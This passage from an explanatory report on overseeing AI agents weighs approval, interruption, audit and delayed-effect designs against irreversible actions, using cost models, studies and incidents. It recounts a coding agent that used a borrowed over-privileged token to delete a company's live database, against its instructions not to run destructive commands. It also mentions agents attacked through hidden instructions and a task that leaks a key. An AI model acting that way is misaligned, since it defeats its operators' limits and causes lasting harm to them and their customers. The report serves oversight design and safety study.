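Later events can remove a way to undo an action. In Chromium and Firefox, reopening the tab recovered the unsaved plain-text draft, but restarting the whole browser lost it. Waiting can have the same effect, since companies overwrite old backups and mail services empty their trash folders.

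Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, build such conditions into a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. It looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the call and gives each one a score from 0 to 1. If an undo works only under a certain condition, it scores zero unless that condition currently holds. A compensating action scores:

w × (1 − loss)

where w is how confident the person who wrote the rule is in it, and "loss" is the part that compensation cannot recover, such as a cancellation fee. With w at 0.95 and a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.76. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest action, and the program refuses any call that scores below 0.80. It would therefore refuse this one. People choose the weights by hand, and Kang and colleagues warn that finding an undo sequence does not prove that it would work.

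Whether an action can be undone may also depend on what the agent did earlier. Fetching a web page normally changes nothing, so it belongs in R0. But if the agent has just read a customer list, it could include names from the list in the web address it requests, and whoever runs that site would receive them. Waghmare and Sufi's system therefore treats a web request as irreversible once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

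They applied this rule to recordings of agents, some of which had been attacked with hidden instructions. In 29 of the successful attacks, they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have required approval for all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval only before the agent changes something. It covered the other 11 because it treats web requests as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the number of approval requests rose only from 1,895 to 1,904. The recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody was there to answer the requests, so the test measures when the rule would require approval, not how much harm it would prevent.

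Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, argue that how hard an action is to undo depends on the actions available to an agent, not on its skill. However well an agent plans, it cannot unsend a delivered email. Their proof follows almost directly from how they define their classes of actions, but their practical advice to change the tools so that mistakes are easier to undo is sound. The browser and file tests suggest changing the tools' surroundings too, since the same edit can be undone if someone saved a copy first, but not once an outsider has read the result.

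### Common tools and rare calls

About a fifth of the tools in the registry are labelled irreversible, while Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the tool calls it sampled appear irreversible. The figures are compatible because the first is a share of available tools and the second is a share of calls made.

An agent might have five tools that let it read files, search them, edit them after saving a copy, run tests and send emails. If only sending emails is irreversible, 20 percent of the agent's tools are irreversible. But if it makes 1,000 calls and eight of them send emails, only 0.8 percent of its calls are irreversible.

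Zhai and colleagues overlook this difference in one of their results. They use the share of tools whose effects nobody can exactly undo to derive a minimum for how many such actions to expect in a run. For the agent with five tools, that minimum would be 200 in 1,000 calls, but the agent made only eight. Their result holds only if those tools' share of the agent's calls is at least as large as their share of its toolbox.

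The studies also define "irreversible" differently. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Either can be right, depending on the email. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the disclosure of a diagnosis.

The 0.8 percent figure may be too low for many uses of agents. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to reverse. Jobs with many small steps, such as repeated file edits, also carry more weight in the sample than jobs that need only a few calls. Claude judged each call separately, so it could have missed harm that built up over several calls. Some of the calls may also have been simulations with no real effect, which makes the figure harder to interpret.

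Even if the estimate is accurate, rare actions can cause most of the harm. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, and each has a 1 percent chance of being a mistake. A mistake costs $5 to put right in 992 of them and causes a permanent loss of $50,000 in the other eight. The expected losses are:

- reversible calls: 992 × 0.01 × $5 ≈ $50
- irreversible calls: 8 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $4,000

In this invented example, 0.8 percent of the calls account for almost 99 percent of the expected loss.

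However, the class of an action does not measure its harm. A company can't recall a newsletter after sending it, but it has no need to if the contents are correct. Waghmare and Sufi note that a compensable mistake can be serious because people may suffer before the compensation arrives. If an agent pays 500 employees a week late, the company can compensate them with interest, but some may already have missed their rent.

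## Which guarantee holds for a given action?

A person can interrupt an action only if it takes effect slowly enough, and an audit can lead to repair only if someone can undo the action. A veto requires neither condition, because a gate holds the action before it starts.

### Four kinds of action

An action is fast if its time to effect is shorter than the person's response time, and slow otherwise. For this comparison, a compensable action counts as reversible if the compensation would fully make up for the harm.

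| | Irreversible | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Veto only. Example: emailing a diagnosis to a stranger | Veto or audit. Example: overwriting a document after saving a copy |
| Slow | Veto or interruption. Example: deleting records that have no backup, one by one, for an hour | Veto, interruption or audit. Example: moving thousands of photos to new folders while recording where each came from |

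The table shows which powers can protect people from an action's harm, provided each power also meets its own conditions. A company should still log its fast, irreversible actions, because the log may help it prevent the next mistake. Zhu and Cai call it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks about an irreversible action only after committing to it.

The same action can move from one cell to another. A ten-minute deletion is slow enough for a manager at a desk to interrupt, but not for one who is asleep, so a company should classify an agent's actions for the hour when people would be slowest to respond. An action can also become harder to undo over time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades financial agents' actions partly by how hard they are to undo, rates a trade within a cancellation window as partially reversible and the release of a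 wire transfer as irreversible. Once the window closes, the trade is much closer to irreversible.

A veto is available in all four cells, but some actions lose their value while waiting for approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for using AI in software security, therefore compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If an intruder is copying files from a company's server, the files may be gone before anyone approves a response. The framework would let an agent block the intruder's address at once, within limits a person set beforehand, as long as the block expires automatically. The person gives up the veto over each block and relies on being able to reverse it.

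The framework treats reversibility as the most important of its five criteria. An agent may disconnect a live server without a person's approval only if the company has tested a way to restore the connection automatically. If an action falls outside the preset limits and cannot wait for approval, the agent should not be able to take it. This protects against a wrong action, but the company then has to accept the damage that a correct action would have prevented.

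### What each guarantee costs

When more than one guarantee is available, cost can help a company choose. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) treat where to place approvals as an economic question and price an autonomous action by its expected harm.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day. Two of them are wrong, and each wrong action does $5,000 of harm. People who oversee the agent cost $60 an hour. The company can choose among three arrangements:

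- A person approves every action, spending 20 seconds on each, and catches 90 percent of the wrong ones.
- A person watches the agent for eight hours and stops 30 percent of the wrong actions in time.
- A person spends an hour reviewing the day's actions afterwards. This repairs 99 percent of the harm if the actions are reversible and none of it if they are irreversible.

| Arrangement | Cost of the person's time | Harm that remains | Total per day |
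|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Approval of every action | $333 | $1,000 | $1,333 |
| Full-time watcher | $480 | $7,000 | $7,480 |
| Audit, irreversible actions | $60 | $10,000 | $10,060 |
| Audit, reversible actions | $60 | $100 | $160 |

Approval is by far the cheapest choice for irreversible actions, and auditing is by far the cheapest for reversible ones. For irreversible actions, auditing costs $60 a day more than doing nothing, unless it helps the company prevent later mistakes.

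The audit figure depends heavily on the assumption that the audit repairs 99 percent of the harm. An hour leaves only 3.6 seconds for each of the 1,000 actions, too little to read them all carefully. The assumption is reasonable if mistakes stand out, for instance because software compares the accounts every evening and lists whatever doesn't match. If the reviewer instead has to read each action for 20 seconds, an hour covers 180 of them. The audit then repairs about 18 percent of the harm and the total rises to $8,260, which makes approval the better choice even for reversible actions. Approval becomes the better choice for these actions when the audit repairs less than about 87 percent of the harm.

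The other assumptions have similar turning points if everything else stays the same:

| Assumption | Value in the example | Where the ranking changes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong actions the approver catches | 90% | Below about 29%, a watcher costs less than approval |
| Share of wrong actions the watcher stops | 30% | Above about 91%, a watcher costs less than approval |
| Harm from each wrong action | $5,000 | Below about $185, no oversight costs less than approval |

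The share of wrong actions a watcher can stop depends on how fast the agent acts. If each action took an hour, one attentive person might stop nearly all the wrong ones, and interruption could then take less effort than approval.

### How well people approve

An experiment suggests that a 90 percent catch rate is optimistic. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of those seven. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 actions, or about eight seconds each. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

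With a catch rate of 59.6 percent, approval in the invented example would cost $4,373 a day, more than three times the original figure but still the cheapest way to oversee irreversible actions. The experiment is an imperfect guide to the real rate because participants had nothing to lose and because unrequested actions can be harmless. For example, 30 of the 34 participants approved an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Participants also refused about 6 percent of the actions that the task required. At that rate, approval in the invented example would block about 59 good actions a day, and the table leaves out the resulting losses.

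Fatigue could lower the catch rate further, since approving 1,000 actions takes more than five and a half hours. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a reviewer 500 requests a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because a tired reviewer may approve a malicious action that a fresh one would have caught. Reviewers also disagree about what is risky. When people rated 125 agent actions, their agreement was only moderate.

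But cutting the number of requests does not by itself make people more careful. In Yan's experiment, one group saw only the requests that an AI model passed on to them, and another set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Both groups answered 10 or 11 requests on average instead of 18. The first group blocked 53.9 percent of the unrequested actions and the second blocked 39.6 percent, compared with 59.6 percent in the group that reviewed every request. The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. When the assistant asked them about unrequested actions, they approved two-thirds. The sessions lasted only minutes, so the experiment cannot show how reviewers behave after 500 requests.

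A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate instead of assuming one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known errors in among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends keeping human review for irreversible, unusual or high-impact actions and letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible ones.

The invented example supports that division. Suppose eight of the 1,000 daily actions are irreversible, in line with Anthropic's estimate of 0.8 percent, and mistakes are equally common among reversible and irreversible actions. If a person approves those eight and audits the rest, the expected cost is about $170 a day, compared with about $239 for auditing everything and $1,333 for approving everything. Eight approvals take less than three minutes, so the reviewer has time to read each one closely.

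Many agents would need more approvals than that. In the harmless runs that Waghmare and Sufi studied, their rules would have required approval for 21.7 percent of calls, including some whose effects could be compensated for. At that rate, the agent in the example would need about 217 approvals a day, which would take a little over an hour and cost $72.

### Can a good record replace approval?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends matching oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. Relaxing them is sensible for common actions, but rare actions may never provide enough evidence that an agent is reliable.

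In the invented example, approving one irreversible action costs about 33 cents and prevents 90 percent of a possible $5,000 loss. Approval is therefore worth its cost if the agent makes a mistake at least once in every 13,500 such actions. To be 95 percent confident that the agent makes mistakes less often than that, a company would need to see about 40,000 such actions in a row without one. That takes 40 days at 1,000 actions a day but nearly 14 years at eight a day, and the company will have replaced the model long before 14 years pass.

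Evidence from reversible actions may help with irreversible ones, but only if the agent makes mistakes at a similar rate on both. Shi and DiFranzo draw the safer conclusion that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs before the agent takes it.

Expected cost also doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. A mistake that costs $10 million once every 1,000 days has the same average cost as losing $10,000 every day, but the single large loss may ruin a company that could budget for the daily one.

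### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The deletion of PocketOS's database belongs in the fast, irreversible cell, even though the company eventually got its data back. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of how it happened.

PocketOS was using the coding program Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. Its credentials did not match, and it set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in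 the account. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the live database.

No gate blocked the deletion. The agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, and it quoted this rule after breaking it. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, according to Railway's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). But the agent sent its request to Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately.

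A narrower token could have worked as a standing prohibition. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one project or environment, but admits that the process did not make this option obvious. Both agree that this token had far more authority than its job required. A token that worked only in the staging environment should have blocked the agent's attempt to delete a live volume.

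Interruption was not feasible either, because the database deletion took nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which was too late to stop it.

This left only repair. Railway kept the customer's ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so the deletion removed them too. The most recent copy Crane could find was three months old. But Railway also kept off-site copies in case of fire or hardware failure, and later recovered the database. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, so PocketOS could not see or load them.

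A careful customer could not have counted on this rescue. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume through the same interface and asked whether Railway could recover the data from any backup (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and pointed to documentation that said so. A company has to classify an agent's action before the agent takes it, based on the recovery the company can rely on, and here it could not rely on any. Railway has since added a delay to deletions through the programming interface.

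### Restored data and a lost Saturday

Reports of how long PocketOS's recovery took range from 30 minutes to several days, mainly because they start the clock at different moments.

Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April, more than 30 hours after the deletion, that Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. By then PocketOS had loaded the three-month-old backup and its customers were working again, but with large gaps in their records. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a "30-hour outage", but by Crane's account the outage was shorter than that and the loss of recent data lasted longer.

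The 30-minute figure is counted from when Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got involved, which was much later than the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Cooper both said Railway restored the data within that time. PC Gamer's figure of "multiple days" is counted from the deletion. Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday 26 April, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows a post dated 27 April, possibly because of a difference in time zones. Either way, the recent data was missing for about two days or slightly more.

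The accounts also differ slightly on how much data was recovered. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data, and Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as "apparently in full". PC Gamer mentions only a more recent backup, which might lack the last entries before the deletion. None explains how Railway or PocketOS combined the recovered database with the records customers had entered since Friday. Replacing the database with the older copy would have erased those records.

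Even a complete recovery would not have undone the harm. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their vehicles, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were still paying PocketOS through its payment provider but no longer had accounts in the restored database.

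Shi and DiFranzo recommend describing an undo by its consequences, which here fall into different classes. Railway could restore the data. PocketOS could perhaps compensate the rental businesses for their extra work, but nobody could undo the disruption to their Saturday. The people at the rental counters had not delegated anything to an agent and had probably never heard of Railway.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

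PocketOS lost its data through a single request, whereas the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 through a long run of trades, each fast and final. Knight's software was ordinary automation, not an AI agent, but the problem of authority was the same. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and explained what went wrong in its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

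Knight used a program called SMARS to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. When the market opened, orders carrying the signal activated the old function on the eighth server.

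The old function originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. The server therefore kept sending orders long after it had filled the original ones.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. A press release from the SEC (2013) describes more than 4 million orders, but the formal order states more precisely that SMARS sent "millions" of orders, which produced the 4 million executions. The next day, Popper (2012) reported Knight's first estimate of the loss, $440 million, or about $10 million a minute. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* later gave $457.6 million.

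A person could not have approved these trades one by one, because 4 million approvals at 20 seconds each would take about 22,000 hours. No one could have interrupted a particular trade either, since Knight was completing nearly 1,500 a second. But the run as a whole lasted long enough for someone to interrupt it. If the losses grew evenly, disconnecting the program after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million.

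When the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer order. But the account combined trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new positions came from. Their main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades were complete. It sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits that applied and fell behind when trading was heavy.

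Knight's staff noticed the problem quickly but took longer to decide what to do. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so its engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. They made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. In terms of the response-time condition, most of the delay came between noticing the problem and stopping the program.

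Knight's staff might have avoided the emergency. From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the program and reported an error with the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

### Limits before the trade

US law already required brokers to have controls that could block orders faster than a person could. The SEC's market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block certain orders before they reach the market. These include orders that would take a customer or the broker past a standing credit or capital limit set in advance, and orders that appear erroneous or duplicated.

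Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected it to the system that sent orders, so the limit could not stop these orders. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. Those positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have blocked new orders after about a second if the positions grew evenly.

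Knight also did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, so nothing stopped the program when 212 orders became thousands and then millions. Knight's price limit did not cover these orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

The rule also required yearly reviews and a certificate from the chief executive. In its reviews, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself failed. In March 2012, the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls did comply. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

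### Why most of the trades stood

The New York Stock Exchange could cancel trades afterwards, but it cancelled very few of Knight's. *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*, by Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak, reports that the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where the price was at least 30 percent above or below the opening price, and let all the other trades stand.

Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, defended this outcome. Financial Planning reports that she saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes across the market. In a statement summarised in CMS's *SEC* (2012), she also argued that clear rules on cancellation had given the market certainty. Every trade had someone on the other side who may have made further decisions because of it, so cancelling them all would have moved part of Knight's loss to people who had done nothing wrong.

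Knight could still compensate for its trades by selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold. This would normally cost very little for one small trade, but Knight had traded so much that it moved the prices. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 percent. The loss averaged about $115 per trade, and a single loss of that size would hardly justify a manager's attention.

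A company therefore cannot classify a run of actions from one of them. It may be able to compensate for a single mistaken refund but not have the money to do so for 50,000. The company should estimate how many such actions the agent could complete before anyone stopped it, and have software block further ones once the total reaches an amount it can afford to lose.

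## Can a delay give people back the power to refuse?

A delay can give people time to refuse an action that would otherwise be too fast to stop, but only if someone notices the action while it is waiting. The service accepts the request as usual but holds back its effect, and a person can cancel it in the meantime. The condition for stopping the action becomes:

response time < hold period + time to effect

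The deletion of PocketOS's database took nine seconds. A 48-hour hold would have given the company about 19,000 times as long to respond.

### Holding back the effect

Suppose a company asks its agent to retire an old product. The agent has to delete the product's database, edit the web pages that mention it and email the customers who bought it. Each job needs a different kind of delay.

The database service can use a hold period for the deletion. At noon on Thursday it marks the database for deletion and notifies the manager. At noon on Saturday it deletes the data, unless someone has cancelled.

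The agent can edit the web pages in a draft area, a private copy of the site. When the agent rereads a page, it sees its own edits, while visitors still see the old version. If the manager approves the edits, the software copies them to the live site. If not, it deletes the draft.

The harness can hold the emails in a queue of outgoing effects, often called an outbox. It stores each finished email and reports it to the agent as queued. The harness sends the emails only when the manager releases them, and if the manager refuses, no customer receives them.

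If the manager does nothing, the database is permanently deleted on Saturday, but the draft and the emails keep waiting for approval. A hold period therefore lets people refuse only until a deadline, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A draft area or an outbox that waits for approval works as a gate.

### The output-commit problem

Designers of fault-tolerant computers dealt with a similar problem long before AI agents existed. Such a computer saves its state at intervals and returns to a saved state after a crash. But as Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, nobody can rely on the outside world to return to its earlier state too. A printer cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine cannot recover money it has handed out.

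Suppose a bank's computer pays out $100, crashes and restarts from a state it saved a minute earlier. Its records show the $100 still in the account, but the customer has already left with the cash. Engineers call this the output-commit problem. To avoid it, the computer must delay any output to the outside world until it has saved enough information to recover the state that produced that output.

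The problem is harder with an agent. The bank's computer can confirm in a fraction of a second that it has stored a record of the withdrawal, and then release the cash. An agent's email has to wait until someone has judged whether it should be sent, which can take hours, and the judgement may be wrong.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix lets the agent make the bookings immediately, since they can be cancelled later, but holds the email until the whole trip is settled.

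The researchers tested Atomix with five kinds of failure that could make a message wrong to send, including a broken tool, a timeout and a veto, and ran 100 trials of each. Atomix released none of the 500 invalid messages, while a system that relied on compensation alone released 400. In a separate check, both delivered all 500 valid messages. The 400 does not predict how often compensation fails in practice, because it reflects failures in four of the five situations the researchers chose. Two other methods also released no invalid messages once the researchers set them up to hold email, so the benefit comes from the delay, not from anything specific to Atomix.

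### Railway's 48 hours

Railway already had a hold period for deletions made through its website, but not for those made through the programming interface that the PocketOS agent used. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how it works for a storage volume:

1. Railway checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second proof of identity if the account has one set up.
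2. It records a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators.
3. It waits for a cancellation or for the 48 hours to run out.
4. If someone cancels, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data for good.

If the process fails, Railway's software clears the deletion time and reports the error, so a fault during the wait leaves the data in place.

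Abdelwahab reports that deletions through the programming interface now wait 48 hours too, and that Railway delays deleting a volume's backups as well.

Abdelwahab's published code shows how a hold can have gaps. It deletes a volume at once if the request does not ask for a delay or lacks details such as the user's identity. Waiting by default would be safer, since a missing detail would then only delay the deletion. In the simplified version of the waiting step, any signal other than a request for delayed deletion ends the wait early. Unless that signal asks for a cancellation, the deletion starts at once. Designers therefore have to make sure that the agent's credentials cannot be used to send a signal that starts the deletion early.

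Even a hold without gaps guarantees nothing unless someone notices the deletion within 48 hours. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday, and the company's founder contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a hold would almost certainly have saved the data. But if an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday at a company where nobody works weekends, the hold ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, and the staff come back on Monday to find the data gone. The email to administrators helps only if one of them reads it and realises that the deletion is a mistake. Someone who receives fifty emails a week about routine clean-ups may not open the one about a mistaken deletion.

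A company is more likely to discover a mistaken deletion if it takes the data offline as soon as the hold begins, because users will complain about the outage while the data is still recoverable. This works well for a live booking system but badly for old tax records that nobody opens until an auditor asks for them.

### Waiting periods on blockchains

Blockchain organisations have used holds for years, often with large sums at stake. In a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), members vote with digital tokens, and software carries out the proposals that pass. A passed proposal can move the whole treasury, and nobody can normally reverse the transfer.

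Many DAOs therefore use a time lock. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock*, the documentation for one widely used type, describes a minimum delay between scheduling an operation and executing it, after which the operation automatically becomes ready to execute. During the delay, people with the "canceller" role can stop it. Other users can argue for cancellation or leave the system, according to OpenZeppelin, so even someone with no power to refuse may be able to get their money out.

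Without a delay, nobody has time to object. In April 2026, attackers took about $280 million from the trading platform Drift (Bloomberg, *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi*, 2026). According to the security firm QuillAudits, two of five key holders had to approve the change that gave the attackers control. The blockchain recorded the first approval at 16:05:18 and the second, which also made the change, one second later. The attackers had collected the signatures days earlier, but there was no time lock, so nobody had a chance to object once the attackers used them.

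BonkDAO lost about $20 million in July 2026 to what it called a "malicious governance proposal" (The Block, *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack*, 2026), even though the proposal had been public for six days. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) explains that the attacker bought about $4 million of tokens, enough to pass the proposal almost alone. Hypernative, which sells monitoring software, argues that a time lock after the vote would probably have stopped the theft.

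A further delay might not have helped, because the voting period had already lasted five days. Some members voted against the proposal, so a few people had seen it. More time would have helped only if someone had understood the danger and been able to cancel the transfer or rally enough opposition.

Earlier in the year, a similar proposal targeted hyUSD, a token run on the Reserve platform. Hypernative alerted Reserve's developers as soon as the proposal appeared. They warned the token holders, who gathered enough votes against it, and the attacker gave up within 24 hours. Hypernative has an interest in telling this story, and much less money was at stake than at BonkDAO. But a 2023 theft from Synthetify also suggests that monitoring matters as much as the delay. Blockworks' *DAO on Solana loses $230K after ‘attack proposal’ goes unnoticed* reports that the proposal was public, yet members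 noticed it only after the money had gone. A draft technical standard for time locks, *ERC-8306*, recommends that monitoring software watch for newly scheduled operations.

A delay can also give people time to negotiate. On 28 July 2024, members of the lending platform Compound unexpectedly passed a proposal to place 499,000 tokens, worth about $24 million, in a scheme run by a group called the Golden Boys. Bankless reported that the transfer was due on 30 July. The group agreed to cancel the proposal in exchange for a new product that would pay token holders, according to Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product*. The voting record, Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), lists the proposal as cancelled. If the tokens had moved as soon as the vote closed, Compound's members would have had much less to bargain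 with.

Lido, a service that pools people's cryptocurrency to earn rewards, lengthens the delay on a change as opposition grows. Holders of one token vote on changes, while holders of another, stETH, have their savings in the system. If holders of 1 percent of the stETH object, the change waits an extra five days, and the delay grows to 45 days at 10 percent, according to Blockworks' *Lido gears up for Dual Governance*. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* adds that at 10 percent, the system blocks the change while the objectors withdraw their money. This gives time to people who are affected by the decision but did not make it. Similarly, if an affected customer objects to an agent's action, a company could extend the agent's two-day hold until a manager has reviewed the case.

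### What silence means

Some coding agents treat silence as consent. Cognition's agent Devin waits thirty seconds for comments on its plan and then starts work, unless the user changes the setting or clicks a button to make it wait for approval. Cognition's *Interactive Planning* recommends that button for complex tasks. Google's agent Jules also approves its own plan after a while if the user leaves the page, and *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* presents this as a convenience: "there is no need to babysit."

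Thirty seconds is too short to study a detailed plan. But approving the plan only lets Jules start writing code in a copy of the project, so a bad plan will mostly waste time. Treating silence as consent is reasonable for that kind of work, but it would be reckless for a bank transfer.

Treating silence as refusal can also go wrong. The coding program Cursor lets its agent ask to switch modes. If the user doesn't answer within 15 seconds, the request expires and is reported to the agent as rejected by the user. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that the agent had skipped its planning mode for this reason. Refusal is usually the cautious outcome, but here it blocked the agent's request to be more careful. A designer should therefore choose the default by its effect rather than its label.

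Railway uses both kinds of default. Its deletions go ahead after 48 hours if no one objects, but users can also collect other changes to a project and review them together, and those changes take effect only when someone deploys them.

| Request | Time to answer | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Devin's plan, by default | 30 seconds | The agent starts work |
| Cursor's change of mode | 15 seconds | The agent stays in its current mode |
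| Deletion of a Railway volume | 48 hours | Railway destroys the data |
| Staged changes at Railway | No limit | The project stays as it is |

Consent by silence is attractive because it seems to require less attention, but someone still has to notice which actions to cancel. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 deletions a year, five of them by mistake. Staff would have to make 1,000 decisions under explicit approval but only five cancellations under a hold. If they notice four of the five mistakes in time, one mistaken deletion still takes effect each year.

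The hold saves work if staff learn of mistakes without looking for them, for instance because customers call when a database goes offline. If staff have to read all 1,000 notices to find the mistakes, the hold takes as much attention as approval and gives a weaker guarantee.

### Approving finished work

A hold only gives people more time, but a draft can also give them more information because the agent does the work before anyone approves it. In Olson and Sarter's experiments, pilots often approved instructions because they could not predict what the automation would do with them. A manager who reviews a draft can look at the result. In the September file case, the old copy held only 7,332 files, but a complete draft would have listed 55,550 deletions before any live file was lost.

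Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that handles an agent's whole task this way. It has three steps:

- **Prepare:** The agent's file changes go into a draft area, and its messages and other outgoing requests go into an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each of them.
- **Validate:** Cordon checks the draft, the outbox and the agent's permissions together. It can ask a person to approve a particular action.
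- **Commit:** If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the approved messages. If it fails, Cordon discards the draft and cancels the messages.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, such as jobs that led the agent to leak a password or delete too many files. With no protection, the harmful effect went through every time. Cordon caught all 45 before commit. Versions of existing defences caught 14 before commit and five afterwards, and missed the other 26.

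The researchers built this test themselves, and its five types of risk closely match the rules that Cordon enforces, so a perfect score shows that Cordon works as they intended, but not that it would catch every harmful task. For the comparison, they also adapted nine types of defence and tested each on just five tasks. The total of 14 does not measure how well a company would do by combining several of them.

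"Caught" also means that Cordon held the effect, and a person who then approves it can still let the harm through. Chen and colleagues ran the tasks under three policies for answering approval requests:

| Setup | Approval requests in 45 tasks | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 0 | 25.6 seconds |
| Cordon, approve everything | 45 | 31.4 seconds |
| Cordon, mixed answers | 40 | 31.1 seconds |
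| Cordon, reject risky actions | 36 | 23.6 seconds |

About one request per task is a light burden compared with approving every call. Rejecting risky actions saved time because it ended those tasks early. But the answers came from preset policies, so the extra six seconds exclude the time a manager would need to read a draft and think about it. Every task was risky, so the test cannot show how often Cordon would interrupt harmless work. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it, but those benchmarks measured only whether the agents got the tasks right.

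Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed. Much like Cordon, *Agentic Transaction* (2026) checks a whole unit of an agent's work before letting it spread further.

### Harm that no single call shows

Judging a whole task can reveal harm that is invisible in each of its steps. In the main example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain an API key, a kind of password for software. It then summarises the logs, writes a repair note and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. A manager would probably approve each step, because investigating an outage requires reading logs and the team needs to know what happened. But if the summary includes the key, sending the message would leak it.

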